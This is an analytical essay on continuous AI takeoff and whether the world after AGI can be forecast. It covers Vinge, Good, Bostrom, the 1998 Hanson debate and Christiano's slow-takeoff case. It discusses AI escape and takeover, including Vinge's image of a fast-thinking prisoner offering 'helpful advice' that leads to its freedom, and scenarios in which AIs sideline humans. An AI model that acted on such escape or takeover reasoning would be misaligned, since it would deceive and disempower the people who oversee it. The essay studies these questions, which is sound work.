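# Continuous AI takeoff and the claim that the world after AGI can be planned

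## The argument and Vinge's horizon

Continuous takeoff is the hypothesis that artificial intelligence will gain overwhelming influence on the world through steady growth, without large jumps above its earlier trend. Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for the research group AI Impacts, describes takeoff as AI's transition from a small source of influence in the world to an overwhelming one. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work humans can do, would arrive during this transition. Superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans in almost every intellectual field, would come after AGI.

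People care about the continuous takeoff hypothesis partly because it seems to imply that they can forecast the world after AGI and plan for it. In 1993 Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer at San Diego State University, argued that nobody could see past the arrival of superhuman intelligence. From about 2018 a rival view gained ground, in which AI improves smoothly, weaker systems change society before stronger ones exist, and the world after AGI therefore grows out of existing institutions. This view answers only part of Vinge's argument, because the pace of change was just one of his two reasons for pessimism about forecasting.

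### Vinge's essay

Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored, predicted that humanity would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. His web page *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a January 1983 piece in *Omni* magazine as his first attempt at the idea in print. The 1993 paper names four routes: computers that "wake up", networks that do so along with their users, computer interfaces so close that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human intellect. The first three depend largely on computer hardware, whose progress had followed a remarkably steady curve. Vinge extrapolated that curve to estimate that superhuman intelligence would arrive between 2005 and 2030. His case for an unforeseeable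 future therefore starts from a smooth trend that he was willing to forecast.

The mechanism predates Vinge and was described by the British mathematician I. J. Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966) opens with the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, which he defined as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design one better still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good thought the first such machine would be the last invention people need make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Vinge accepted the argument for an intelligence explosion but rejected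 the hope of control, because he thought such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

He also gave a reason to expect the loop to run fast. Animals adapt and invent, but often no faster than natural selection, which has to test everything in the real world. Humans can run these tests in their heads, thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such tests at much higher speeds would differ from humans as radically as humans differ from the lower animals.

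Vinge suggested that science-fiction writers were perhaps the first to feel the consequences, because they try to write specific stories about what technology may do. They had once been able to set their wildest fantasies millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations led to an unknowable future that was close at hand. They felt "an opaque wall across the future". Even an interplanetary empire now seemed to belong to a post-human age, as only a galactic one might have before. Vinge called the event a singularity, a point at which people have to discard their models of the world. "Prediction horizon" is a convenient name for the same point.

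Vinge expected the singularity to arrive faster than any earlier technical revolution. He thought it would probably be a surprise, perhaps even to researchers who had only been adjusting a few parameters. He could offer only an analogy, the rise of humankind, for what would happen "a month or two (or a day or two)" later.

### Speed and strangeness

The essay gives two explanations of why the wall is opaque. One is that events will move too fast for anyone to follow. The other is that the minds driving those events will be of a kind that humans cannot model, however quickly or slowly they arrive.

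Vinge distinguished weak from strong superhumanity. A weakly superhuman mind is like a human mind but much faster. His example was a prisoner in a house whose masters outside think a million times more slowly. Over some years of the prisoner's own time, Vinge wrote, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that incidentally led to freedom. Strong superhumanity is more than added speed. To show the difference, Vinge asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach any human insight after a thousand years of dog life. He complained that most speculation about superintelligence used the weak model, and he thought the best guesses about the world after the singularity would come from thinking about the strong one.

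In the closing pages of *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge tried to picture life after the singularity. He thought strongly superhuman minds would probably communicate at far higher bandwidths than speech, so parts of a self could be copied and merged, and self-awareness could grow or shrink to fit the problem. He then considered the kindest version he could imagine, in which humans become their own successors and live as long as they like. Even then, a mind of fixed capacity would after a few thousand years look more like a repeating tape loop than a person, and a mind that kept growing might have no fellow-feeling left for the person it began as. He concluded that the era would be strange "no matter how cleverly and benignly it is brought to be".

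That sentence matters for the gradualist argument, and so does a remark early in the essay, where Vinge distinguishes his idea from John von Neumann's talk of ever-accelerating technology. For Vinge, "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity"; without it, fast progress would only produce a glut of technical riches that society never properly absorbed. He later calls the intellectual runaway the "essence" instead. But in that passage he is imagining a world where the runaway never comes because nothing ever "wakes up", so superhuman minds are a condition of it there too, and speed alone does not make a singularity on either wording.

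If AI approached the superhuman level over years, without a jump, people would be much less surprised and could keep up somewhat more easily. But a gradual takeoff can end in the same minds as a sudden one, so any difficulty in predicting the future that comes from the minds themselves would remain.

Vinge allowed for a gradual run-up to the singularity. He expected to see the automation of higher and higher-level jobs, true technological unemployment, and radical ideas becoming commonplace ever sooner. He also described a gradual route, intelligence amplification, in which people using better networks and interfaces become superhuman together. This was already under way in 1993, mostly unrecognised by the people building it, and he thought the Internet might bring on the singularity before anything else. He wrote that the idea of the singularity would become commonplace, but that the event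 might still be "a great surprise and a greater unknown".

A gradualist can answer that nobody needs to see the whole way from here. If each generation of systems is only somewhat stranger than the last, people who live with one generation can forecast the next, and the horizon recedes as they approach it. I think this is the best reply available, and it works against the claim that the future is unknowable from every point along the way. But it offers only a series of short forecasts, and doesn't let anyone at the start foresee the world many generations on. It also assumes that human forecasters will keep understanding the systems around them. Vinge returned to these questions in September 1998 with a list of scenarios, in an email debate with Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998).

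### The argument in five steps

The inference from gradual progress to a plannable future usually turns up in pieces. Put together, it runs as follows.

1. Capability rises without large jumps. Guns went from the arquebus, in some ways worse than the crossbow, to the musket and later the rifle, with no single leap.
2. So weaker systems change the world first and show what stronger ones will do. An AI that could do a junior programmer's job would upset software firms, and expose its typical faults, before anyone had an AI that could run a laboratory.
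3. So institutions have time to respond. A legislature might see the first lay-offs and reform unemployment insurance before the larger wave came.
4. So the world after AGI grows out of present institutions. Firms staffed largely by AI would still hold property, pay taxes and answer to courts whose rules descend from today's.
5. So people can forecast that world and plan for it. They could draft laws on the rights of digital beings before any court needed them.

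This is a reconstruction. No single author defends the whole sequence, and some hold one step while denying another.

The example of guns comes from *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, an essay that grew out of discussions on the forum LessWrong. It argues that most technologies consist of many small innovations and work tolerably well without a few of them, so whatever engineers can do in a year they can usually do slightly less well in nine-tenths of a year. Exceptions include fission chain reactions, which don't occur until many breakthroughs are combined, and powered flight, which arrived abruptly partly because so few people were working on it. The dispute over step 1 is largely about whether general intelligence has a threshold like that of a chain reaction.

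On step 2, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who became the best-known advocate of the gradual view in 2018, expects weaker AI systems to have radically transformed the world before anyone builds powerful AGI (*Arguments about fast takeoff*). He puts the probability of a fast takeoff at about one in three, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Even if he is right about the transformation, people still have to learn the right things from it. The forum post *how do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* draws a comparison with the first nuclear bomb and the particle colliders at CERN, where a definite threshold gave people a clear moment to stop and check. When capabilities grow slowly, researchers may take each small step without much scrutiny. This is a guess from very few cases, as the post acknowledges.

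The claim that writers most often treat as obvious is that institutions will have time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, includes it in its description of the gradual view, in which a path that unfolds over years provides time to observe progress, develop safety measures and adapt governance. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a catalogue of arguments about AI risk, records a similar inference, that society will have time to debate and respond because computing infrastructure takes years to build. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) defines a "soft takeoff" as one that proceeds slowly and permits significant human intervention. A soft takeoff therefore leaves room to act by definition, but writers still have to show that a takeoff without jumps will be soft.

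Even a continuous takeoff might be hard to plan for. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the research organisation Forethought asks readers to imagine the technological change of 1925 to 2025 happening to people who were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day, about a tenth of the usual waking time. The technology advances without jumps, but decisions get worse because people, and institutions with rigid schedules, do not speed up with it. The paper also gives an argument for planning that does not depend on gradual change. Forethought wants preparation in advance, on matters such as the rights of digital beings and the allocation of resources in space, because the intelligence explosion will leave too little time for long deliberation or trial and error. In effect, this accepts a good part of step 5 but rejects step 3.

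As for step 4, institutions might persist without doing much for the people who built them. *nice ish smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* assumes a smooth takeoff, AI that is at first more or less aligned or under control, a protected zone for the Earth and something like property rights. It still forecasts, with only moderate confidence, that ordinary humans and most of their interests will die out within a few decades. In this scenario, the AIs trade through coordination mechanisms that ordinary humans are too slow to join. Someone can therefore accept nearly every gradualist premise and still be frightened.

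### Continuous does not mean slow

"Continuous" describes the shape of a takeoff curve, not its duration. Takeoff can be fast and still continuous, as *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) notes, and it can be fast without any one actor being far ahead. The blog post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* argues that a smooth takeoff may well take less calendar time than a sharp one, because AI contributes to AI research throughout instead of only near the end.

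The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), sorted takeoffs by how long they take to go from human-level AI to superintelligence, and described what responses each would allow.

| Bostrom's term | Duration | Room for a political response |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Decades or centuries | Governments can try approaches in sequence, train new experts and negotiate treaties |
| Moderate | Months or years | Governments can apply the systems they have, with too little time to build new ones |
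| Fast | Minutes, hours or days | Almost everything depends on earlier preparations |

Bostrom says that a slow takeoff gives politics time to adapt, and gradualists can fairly cite him for it, but he means a takeoff lasting decades or centuries. He adds that better solutions would gradually come into view during a slow takeoff and make most of the earlier preparations obsolete. His account is therefore better support for the claim that institutions can respond than for the claim that the plans can be drawn up now.

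Nor did he think a slow takeoff likely. As the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 6* sets out, he considered a fast or moderate one more probable, on the strength of a schematic equation:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort going into improving the system, weighted by quality, and recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement. The "crossover" is the point where the system begins to supply most of the effort itself. In one of Bostrom's examples, a constant outside effort *c* doubles the system's intelligence *I* every 18 months, with recalcitrance falling as 1/*I*. From the crossover, where *I* equals *c*, Bostrom adds the system's own effort, and intelligence grows at a rate of (*c* + *I*) × *I*. The next doubling then takes 7.5 months, and a thousandfold gain takes just under 18.

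Intelligence rises continuously along this curve, but its growth rate jumps at the crossover because Bostrom adds the system's contribution all at once. Using the second formula from the start removes the jump. Growth after the crossover is unchanged, but the last doubling before it takes about ten and a half months instead of 18, so removing the discontinuity makes the takeoff faster in this toy model.

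Christiano and Bostrom mean different things by "slow takeoff". Christiano means that world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within one year. In a passage quoted in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, he says the gap between AI that brings 50% economic growth and AI that brings 100% is likely to be "years rather than months or decades". A gap of that length falls in Bostrom's middle band, where there is no time to build new political systems. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, two Oxford researchers, use "slow" for years or decades, which spans two of Bostrom's bands. Applying Bostrom's reassurance about slow takeoff to Christiano's version therefore combines claims about different lengths of time.

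Another difference is that Bostrom starts measuring at human-level AI, whereas Christiano's gap can fall before it. Christiano told an interviewer that he saw rough agreement among safety researchers that progress will probably have exploded by the time AI reaches human level. He said they disagree over how much the world will already have changed by then. His version of the gradual view therefore gives institutions time mostly before AGI.

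## The 1998 debate over what can be known beyond superintelligence

In 1998, twenty years before Christiano made his case for slow takeoff, Robin Hanson organised a critical discussion of Vinge's claim that nobody can see past superhuman intelligence. Hanson, an economist then at the University of California, Berkeley, thought people had discussed the idea thousands of times but never long enough to test it. He invited 34 people to write comments, including I. J. Good and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, as Hanson (1998) explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Thirteen people wrote comments, though Good and Minsky did not, and Vinge answered them. For two weeks in September, anyone could then join the debate on the email list of the Extropians, a movement that hoped to overcome human limits through technology.

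Hanson's commentators mainly objected to the word "unknowable". In a 1995 interview in *Wired* magazine, an extract of which Elon University has preserved, Vinge said that he used the term "singularity" because things are "completely unknowable" once machines become smarter than people. Vinge wrote in his replies to the commentators that most people he had talked to doubted that anyone could build a mind equal to a human one. The commentators were more willing to accept that this was possible, but disputed whether the minds that came next would be beyond human understanding.

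### Bostrom's case against unpredictability

In 1998, Bostrom pointed out that writers used "singularity" for at least three different claims. Verticality means that technological progress becomes extremely fast, superintelligence means that minds far beyond the human level appear, and unpredictability means that nobody can know in advance what the world will be like afterwards. Vinge seemed to hold all three, but one can be true without the others, and Bostrom doubted unpredictability even assuming the other two. His defence of forecasting therefore does not depend on progress being gradual.

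Bostrom thought that people underrated how strong the claim of unpredictability was. Most people would admit that they know little about the world after superintelligence, but the claim is also that they cannot learn more. If that were so, nobody could tell how a present action would affect that world, and nobody would have a reason to try to make superintelligence arrive in a desirable way. Someone could accept this consequence and conclude that steering is hopeless, so Bostrom also needed examples of things that people can predict.

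Bostrom argued that a superintelligence would probably start a wave of space colonisation, spreading in a sphere at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He therefore disagreed with Vinge, who had suggested that humans see no alien civilisations because the aliens have become too strange to interact with. Bostrom also argued that if several independent agents competed after the singularity, economic rationality would make some of their behaviour predictable, although he suspected that there might be only one agent.

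Bostrom's most ambitious proposal was to forecast from values. People would create the superintelligence, or become it, so they could influence what it wanted, and its technology would let it reshape the world as it wished. A forecaster should therefore ask what the most influential people are likely to value when the first superintelligence appears. Each plausible set of values would be best satisfied by a particular state of the world, and Bostrom expected events to run towards one of these states as if along a track, an idea he called the track hypothesis. Even someone who knew the track, for example that the future would contain as much pleasure as possible, might be unable to work out which physical structures produce the most pleasure, or to imagine what living in that future would be like.

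The proposal works only if the builders give the system the values they intend. Bostrom conceded that a serious mistake could give it unintended values, and he did not expect a superintelligence to choose worthier goals on its own. He wrote that it could devote itself to turning the universe into park benches, though he found it hard to imagine why anyone would build such a system. If such mistakes are common, surveying what powerful people want is a poor way to predict what happens.

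Even without mistakes, the track hypothesis supports a different kind of planning from the gradualist's. On Bostrom's account, the builders' values could do away with every present institution, so the account tells a legislator little about whether AI-run firms will pay taxes. Economic reasoning would help more, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a young AI theorist and later a leading defender of hard takeoff, denied that it would still apply. He argued in his comment that ordinary expectations rest on evolution, large-scale physics and dealings among mortals, and that none of these would constrain a superintelligence. He asked whether there would still be conflicting goals, limited resources or more than one agent.

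Michael Nielsen, a quantum physicist, counted an event as at least partly predictable whenever the evidence justifies giving some outcomes a higher probability than others. Nobody could be certain beforehand that Bill Clinton would defeat Bob Dole in the American presidential election, for example, but the evidence made it very likely. Nielsen added that people can rule out some futures without knowing what technology will exist. In 1982, two groups of researchers used facts about quantum mechanics known since the 1920s to show that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, so even a superintelligence will not build one.

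Nielsen was less sure that anyone could say much about social, political and economic institutions, observing that such forecasts are hard enough within existing society. His argument therefore gives weaker support to step 5, because a planner mostly wants to know about institutions and his best examples concern physics and computation.

The Australian science-fiction writer Damien Broderick drew on a classification by Anders Sandberg, a Swedish writer on the future of humanity. Sandberg distinguished the transcension, in which people change into something completely different and unknowable, from the inflexion point, where the S-shaped curve of progress begins to level off, and from Vinge's prediction horizon. Broderick thought the horizon resembled the transcension only because of human ignorance, because people can become unable to predict the future without any change in physics or human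 nature. Sandberg considered the transcension the most dangerous of the three ideas, because people who accept it tend to stop inquiring and to feel helpless.

### Goldfish, insects and human understanding

Vinge had compared the gap between superhuman minds and people to that between people and goldfish. Hanson replied that creatures do not fall on a single scale where each finds those above it unintelligible. Goldfish fail to understand people mainly because they seem incapable of abstract thought. Humans have general language and abstract reasoning, which they can apply to sciences of mind. Hanson thought this was enough to grasp the general nature of minds much more capable than our own. If the best account of those minds needed new concepts, he saw little reason to doubt that someone could explain those concepts to us. Researchers had, after all, learned a great deal about quantum computers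 after only a few years of serious work.

He accepted that minds able to run faster and modify themselves might make the future harder to see. But he thought our vision still "fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual", with no sharp horizon. That would mean people can foresee the near future clearly and later events dimly, so they have a reason to keep trying.

Hanson's argument gives better support to the claim that people could understand developments beyond superintelligence than to the claim that they could forecast them. A chess beginner who knows the rules can follow a grandmaster's explanation of a brilliant move but could not have predicted the move, though the beginner can predict that the grandmaster will win. Human forecasters might similarly foresee some results and understand other developments only after someone explains them.

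Hal Finney, a software developer, argued that people might be able to make limited predictions about posthumans without fully understanding them. Insects probably do not understand anything, he wrote on the mailing list, yet their instincts contain a working model of the world. A butterfly treats a person as a large animal to avoid, which is sensible because some people who approach it want to catch it. Lice, fleas and cockroaches have thrived alongside humans without understanding them. People might likewise predict the posthuman behaviour that matters at their own level and miss the rest.

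The insect analogy is less reassuring about planning than it seems. Insects got their instincts through natural selection, which kills those whose responses fail, and people want to get their plans for superintelligence right without that kind of trial and error. A butterfly's model of humans also doesn't help it when a developer drains its meadow. Finney showed that lesser minds can predict something about greater ones, but the predictions may leave out what matters most for survival.

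Vinge said he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. He restated his position that superhuman intelligence appeared plausible if technical progress continued for another few years, and that its existence would yield forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He called this the mild form of his claim and thought it very credible. His intuition still favoured the strong form, but over the previous five or ten years he had found a view like Hanson's increasingly plausible. He imagined a creature whose self-aware part was not much deeper than a human being, but which drew on vast unconscious machinery for coordinating information. To an observer, it would seem like a person with extraordinarily good intuition.

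This concession settled much of the dispute over what can be known. In *Singularity* (1998), Hanson wrote to the list that he was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", and that the new wording was hard to object to. The milder claim is that forecasting the world after superintelligence is harder than forecasting past changes, and how much harder is open to argument.

Michael Lorrey, another contributor to the list, argued that the singularity would always lie in the future. As people became more intelligent, they would also become better at imagining what came next, so they would never reach a point they could not see past. This is an early version of the gradualist argument that the horizon recedes as we approach it. Vinge agreed that someone who became greater than human would regard the event as a horizon. He kept the stronger word "singularity" partly because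 he doubted that this would still be the same person. He wrote that a child in some sense contains the embryo it grew from, but the change is too large for anyone to call it crossing a horizon. People who become superintelligent may be able to see what comes next, but that does not help those who stay human and want to make plans.

### How fast the change would come

Hanson thought the remaining dispute was about timing. He wrote that most thoughtful people accept that their descendants might become unimaginable over a billion years, but Vinge expected this change within a few years of the first superhuman AI. Hanson complained that Vinge acknowledged a slower transition was possible, yet his only argument for a fast one was an analogy between evolution, human thought and faster machine simulation.

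Hanson read the analogy as a claim that progress speeds up as processors get faster, and saw two problems with it. Progress had accelerated greatly over the hundred thousand years up to about a century ago, while the human brain ran at the same speed. Over the last century, processors had become vastly faster without much increase in economic growth. Finney replied that computers might still have been too small a part of the world's total thinking power to matter, and that they would dominate it within a few decades. Hanson answered that if computing power kept growing at its current rate even when it dominated the economy, the economy would double perhaps every two years, and he was not sure that was fast enough for Vinge's scenario. World output now takes decades to double. Hanson also estimated from historical trends, in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), that the economy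 might switch to a much faster mode of growth in roughly another century and a half.

The closest thing to a coherent argument for explosive growth that Hanson could find was a calculation by Yudkowsky. Suppose that computers doing the work of human researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. The faster machines then do two years' worth of thinking in one calendar year, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The total time is

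2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

and after four years computing power is infinite. This is another fast takeoff without a jump.

Hanson objected that the number of people had tripled since 1930 without a matching fall in the time computers take to double in speed. He added that no one would expect that time to halve if the industry doubled its research staff next year. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the calculation as an illustration of positive feedback, not a realistic forecast. He expected several sharp spikes, from nanotechnology, quantum computing and AI that improved its own software. Hanson and Yudkowsky later resumed the argument in a debate that anticipated the exchange of 2021 and that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2013) collected as a book.

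Max More, a philosopher and prominent Extropian, doubted that superintelligence would follow quickly from human-level AI or that it would change everything within weeks. He pointed out that human scientists already have human-level intelligence and have not yet made anyone much smarter, so human-level AIs might not manage it easily either. Even AIs that thought faster would still have to wait for experiments. He thought the step to great superintelligence could take years, decades or even centuries.

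More also thought that a sudden superintelligence would have gradual effects. It would need money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines, and it would mostly have to work at their pace. Businesses had used computers for decades before productivity visibly improved, because they had to reorganise their work first. He predicted "a Surge, not a Singularity". His conclusion resembles step 4 of the gradualist argument but does not depend on step 1.

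The strength of this argument depends on whether superintelligences need everyone else. More allowed that millions of fast human-level minds working together would bring impressively fast improvements, and that full nanotechnology and robotics would weaken the physical constraints. Software is easy to copy, so a world with only one or two such minds may not last long. In his reply to another commentator, the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford, Vinge thought that superhuman minds would soon have their own infrastructure and would not depend much on the people left behind.

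Sandberg came closer to the gradualist view of 2018. He doubted that superintelligence would give its first owner power over everyone else, because there would already be earlier research, prototypes and competing groups. The United States built nuclear weapons first but failed to stop other countries from acquiring them. But competition does not guarantee a slow transition. Vinge imagined two states racing to build military superintelligence, each convinced that the first to succeed would win permanently. As each spied on the other, the race would come down to a few final hours in which both took very big chances. He thought this might cause human extinction, and he hoped for a slow transition because it would be "ever so much safer".

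### Soft takeoff as a kind of singularity

In *Singularity*, a message Hanson forwarded on 16 September, Vinge (1998) listed three possibilities "for planning purposes": the singularity might not happen or might not be recognised, there might be a hard takeoff, or there might be a soft one. Asked to bet, he thought a very hard takeoff most likely, arising from large numbers of small networked computers. His second choice was no singularity, because programmers never learn to manage complex software. Intelligence amplification and "Metaman" tied for third. He thought intelligence amplification might develop slowly and then become explosive. In "Metaman", humanity and its machines would gradually form a single superhuman organism, probably with a very gentle takeoff.

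Vinge planned for the singularity even though he expected a hard takeoff, which would leave the least time to respond. He told Hanson that if the takeoff is soft, speculating about what superhuman minds might be like is "a matter of life and death". On this view, forecasting is more valuable if the takeoff is gradual, because people would have time to act on the forecasts.

The message exasperated Hanson, who had hoped to debate a specific claim. He concluded that by "singularity" Vinge meant little more than that big changes will come when superhumans exist. Vinge's dramatic opinions about speed were separate from the concept. Hanson saw this as a weakness, but the separation means that a soft takeoff would not refute Vinge.

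Vinge proposed signs that would show which scenario was unfolding. If no singularity was coming, large software projects would go on failing. As a possible explanation, he suggested, without claiming it was true, that the effectiveness of software might grow only with the logarithm of hardware power, so each tenfold improvement in hardware would add the same amount. A sign that a singularity was coming would be a move from programs that engineers specify exactly to unpredictable systems grown by biological methods, which people might describe in animal terms within ten or fifteen years. Neural networks, which engineers train rather than write rule by rule, fit this description fairly well, and they began to dominate image recognition at about the time he named. None of these signs would show whether the takeoff would be hard or soft.

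In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge (2005) defined both kinds of takeoff as transitions "through the Singularity". A soft takeoff takes years, and people might disagree about when it began and ended. A hard takeoff might take less than 100 hours, come without obvious warning, like an avalanche or an earthquake, and would quite possibly be beyond any rational planning. He described the world after either kind of transition as intrinsically less knowable than the world before it.

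He was hopeful about a soft takeoff and suggested pursuing one through intelligence amplification. Better tools for thinking might not slow the transition, but they could help researchers keep up with events and let many people offer advice. He passed on a friend's warning that humans have violent instincts millions of years old, so amplifying human intelligence could be dangerous too. In response, he proposed encouraging public research, since nobody could ban secret military work, and spreading the benefits widely.

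In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, Vinge (2005) told an audience of computer specialists to distrust any trend extrapolation, however sophisticated, and any single grand projection. He advised them to work out several credible scenarios and watch for signs of each, while accepting that this would not cover every surprise. His advice is a reason to doubt gradualists who treat a smooth trend as enough to plan by, and also to doubt his own extrapolated date for superhuman intelligence.

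Vinge still considered a hard takeoff plausible in 2008. His *Signs of the singularity*, published that year in *IEEE Spectrum*, describes a research group that tries variations on its general theory until one experiment works and transforms the world within hours. Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge's Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum* quotes his two reasons, which were the speed at which malicious software such as the Slammer worm can spread and his old analogy with the rise of humans. The worm shows how fast a finished program can copy itself across a network, but not how fast a program can become more intelligent.

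Vinge's notes for a 2010 lecture came closer to identifying the limits of what gradual change can reveal. Asked whether people now knew more about the world after the singularity, Vinge (2010) answered "no", because its leading minds would be beyond us. He answered "maybe yes" when asked the same about the run-up. People and the tools that extend their abilities were already part of the process, he wrote, and could keep up with its early stages and perhaps influence them.

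## The 2018 case that AI will transform the world before AGI

Vinge thought in 2010 that people might keep up with the early stages of the run-up to superintelligence. In *Takeoff speeds*, Paul Christiano (2018) claimed that those stages would themselves transform the world before AGI, because slightly weaker AI would arrive first and have nearly as large an effect. He published the essay on his blog on 24 February, a day after AI Impacts published a review of the arguments that AI will make a sudden leap near AGI. Katja Grace had started collecting those arguments because years of debate had changed few minds. In *Will AI see sudden progress?*, Grace (2018) noted that Christiano "had basically the same idea at the same time".

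### Slow takeoff as a rate of growth

Christiano's test for a slow takeoff is a complete four-year doubling of world output before the first one-year doubling. An economy that doubles every *T* years grows at a yearly rate of

*g* = 2^(1/*T*) − 1

| Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 23 years | 3%, roughly today's rate |
| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

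A slow takeoff includes four years in which growth averages about six times today's rate. Christiano also expects world output to double over eight years before it doubles over two. In the fast takeoff he describes, growth jumps from 3% a year to 3,000% without a period of 30% growth in between.

In a later forum comment, Christiano worked out what it would take to meet his definition. He assumed that AI can replace human labour perfectly, so that world output is human output plus AI output, and that AI output triples every year. With human output set at 1, total output first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 1 to 3, which takes the total from 2 to 4. Four years before AI output reaches 1, it is 1/81, so the total rises from about 1.01 to 2 over those four years. This is slightly less than a doubling, but ordinary growth in human output makes up the difference, so the takeoff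 just qualifies as slow.

If AI output grows fivefold a year instead, the first one-year doubling of world output begins when AI output is a third of human output. World output has grown by only about a third over the previous four years, so the takeoff counts as fast. If AI output multiplies by 2.5 each year, the one-year doubling begins when AI output is twice human output. World output has nearly tripled over the previous four years, so the takeoff counts as slow. AI output follows a smooth exponential curve in every case, so a continuous takeoff can be fast on Christiano's definition simply because the exponential is steep.

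When he wrote this comment, Christiano thought the output of general AI systems was more than tripling each year. He expected the real takeoff to be slower than the model implied, because humans and AI working together produce more than the sum of what each produces alone. He thought there was perhaps a 30% chance that AI's difficulty with long tasks would be enough by itself to make the takeoff clearly slow.

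*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano gave a one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff, close to the 30% he says he gave when he wrote the essay. In the later comment he raised this to between 40% and 50%, but he placed almost all of that probability on worlds close to the boundary between slow and fast. His probability of an abrupt leap, which Rob Bensinger, another participant in the debate, had discussed as "teleportation", had fallen below 10%.

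### A slightly worse AI comes first

Christiano argues that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the technology itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse AGI before anyone builds AGI. He also argues that this slightly worse AGI would have almost the same effect on economic growth and military power. He concludes that most of the change will happen before AGI exists. Christiano thinks the argument has a great historical track record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

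A reader on the forum LessWrong restated the position in terms of trade-offs, and Christiano agreed. Designers have to give up some of one good quality to get more of another, for example some speed for the ability to learn a wider range of tasks. The best combinations available at any time form a frontier, which Christiano expects to move outwards continuously. He gives the same answer to people who think that AI will improve radically once it crosses a threshold of universality, beyond which it can learn anything. If universality is so useful, he argues, designers will accept a slow and expensive system to get it, so the first universal AI will be weak and will appear well before AI transforms the world.

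The argument depends on Christiano's expectation that people will see AGI coming and invest heavily. He thinks it is easier to make large improvements to things on which nobody has spent much money. In the conversation between Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), he said that an AGI project would be competing with an industry that had put trillions of dollars into research. In his essay, he supposes that a company can raise a sum *X* to train an AI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, he argues, it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for someone to raise half of *X* to train an AI that could merely transform the world, and to collect six months of enormous profits.

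The premise about effects is the more doubtful of the two, because an AI that is nearly as capable might not be allowed to do nearly as much. Yudkowsky attacked it at length in a 2021 conversation with Christiano. Christiano conceded that a hard takeoff was very likely if people were unwilling or unable to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to what AI could do, and then one day became willing. A government that banned the use of weak AI in research and later lifted the ban might therefore cause the jump that Christiano thinks unlikely.

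### Chimpanzees and humans

Christiano considers evolution the best argument for a fast takeoff. Humans and chimpanzees diverged a few million years ago, which is a short time in evolution, yet only humans build nuclear power stations. If an AI slightly worse than AGI were like a chimpanzee, it would be of little use, and the world would look much the same until AGI arrived.

Christiano answers that evolution did not optimize chimpanzees for usefulness. A chimpanzee's life depends very little on designing technology, doing science or passing on knowledge, so simple changes that natural selection did not favor might make chimpanzees much better at these things. Natural selection also does not favor abilities for their benefit to distant generations, and it acts mainly on individuals, who gain much less from shared knowledge than a whole group does. AI developers will aim for usefulness all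 along, so their equivalent of a chimpanzee would be nothing like a real one. Christiano thinks it would almost certainly have given its owner a decisive strategic advantage in the world of 2018, meaning a lead large enough to dominate everyone else.

He also argues that evolution's sudden leap is limited evidence that intelligence is a special technology that improves in jumps. Suppose intelligence is instead an ordinary technology that improves smoothly when people work on it, and let *p* be the chance that evolution would still have produced a sudden leap because it was selecting for something else. The probability of the leap is then at least *p* if intelligence is ordinary and at most 1 if it is special, so observing the leap can multiply the odds that intelligence is special by no more than 1/*p*. Someone who sets *p* at one half and starts out 10% confident that intelligence is special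 should end up at most about 18% confident.

This limits how much the human leap can support a fast takeoff, but it gives no reason to expect a slow one. The size of the limit also depends on *p*, and *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a later forum essay, gives some reasons to lower *p*. It divides Christiano's answer into two claims. The first, that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, gets rough odds of 50%. The second, that humans will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AI systems, gets rough odds of 30%.

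The essay considers three explanations of why no other species has advanced culture. It gives a 45% probability to Christiano's explanation, that evolution did not directly select for culture, 40% to the explanation that culture isn't much use to a species without other mental skills, and 15% to the explanation that culture is too complex for such a species to acquire. The second explanation draws on work suggesting that culture becomes rapidly more useful as copying becomes more accurate. If each learner copies a skill correctly 90% of the time, the skill passes along a chain of ten people on average, and at 95% the average chain has twenty. A small improvement in ability can therefore produce a large gain in accumulated knowledge, and this kind of threshold would make an AI takeoff abrupt.

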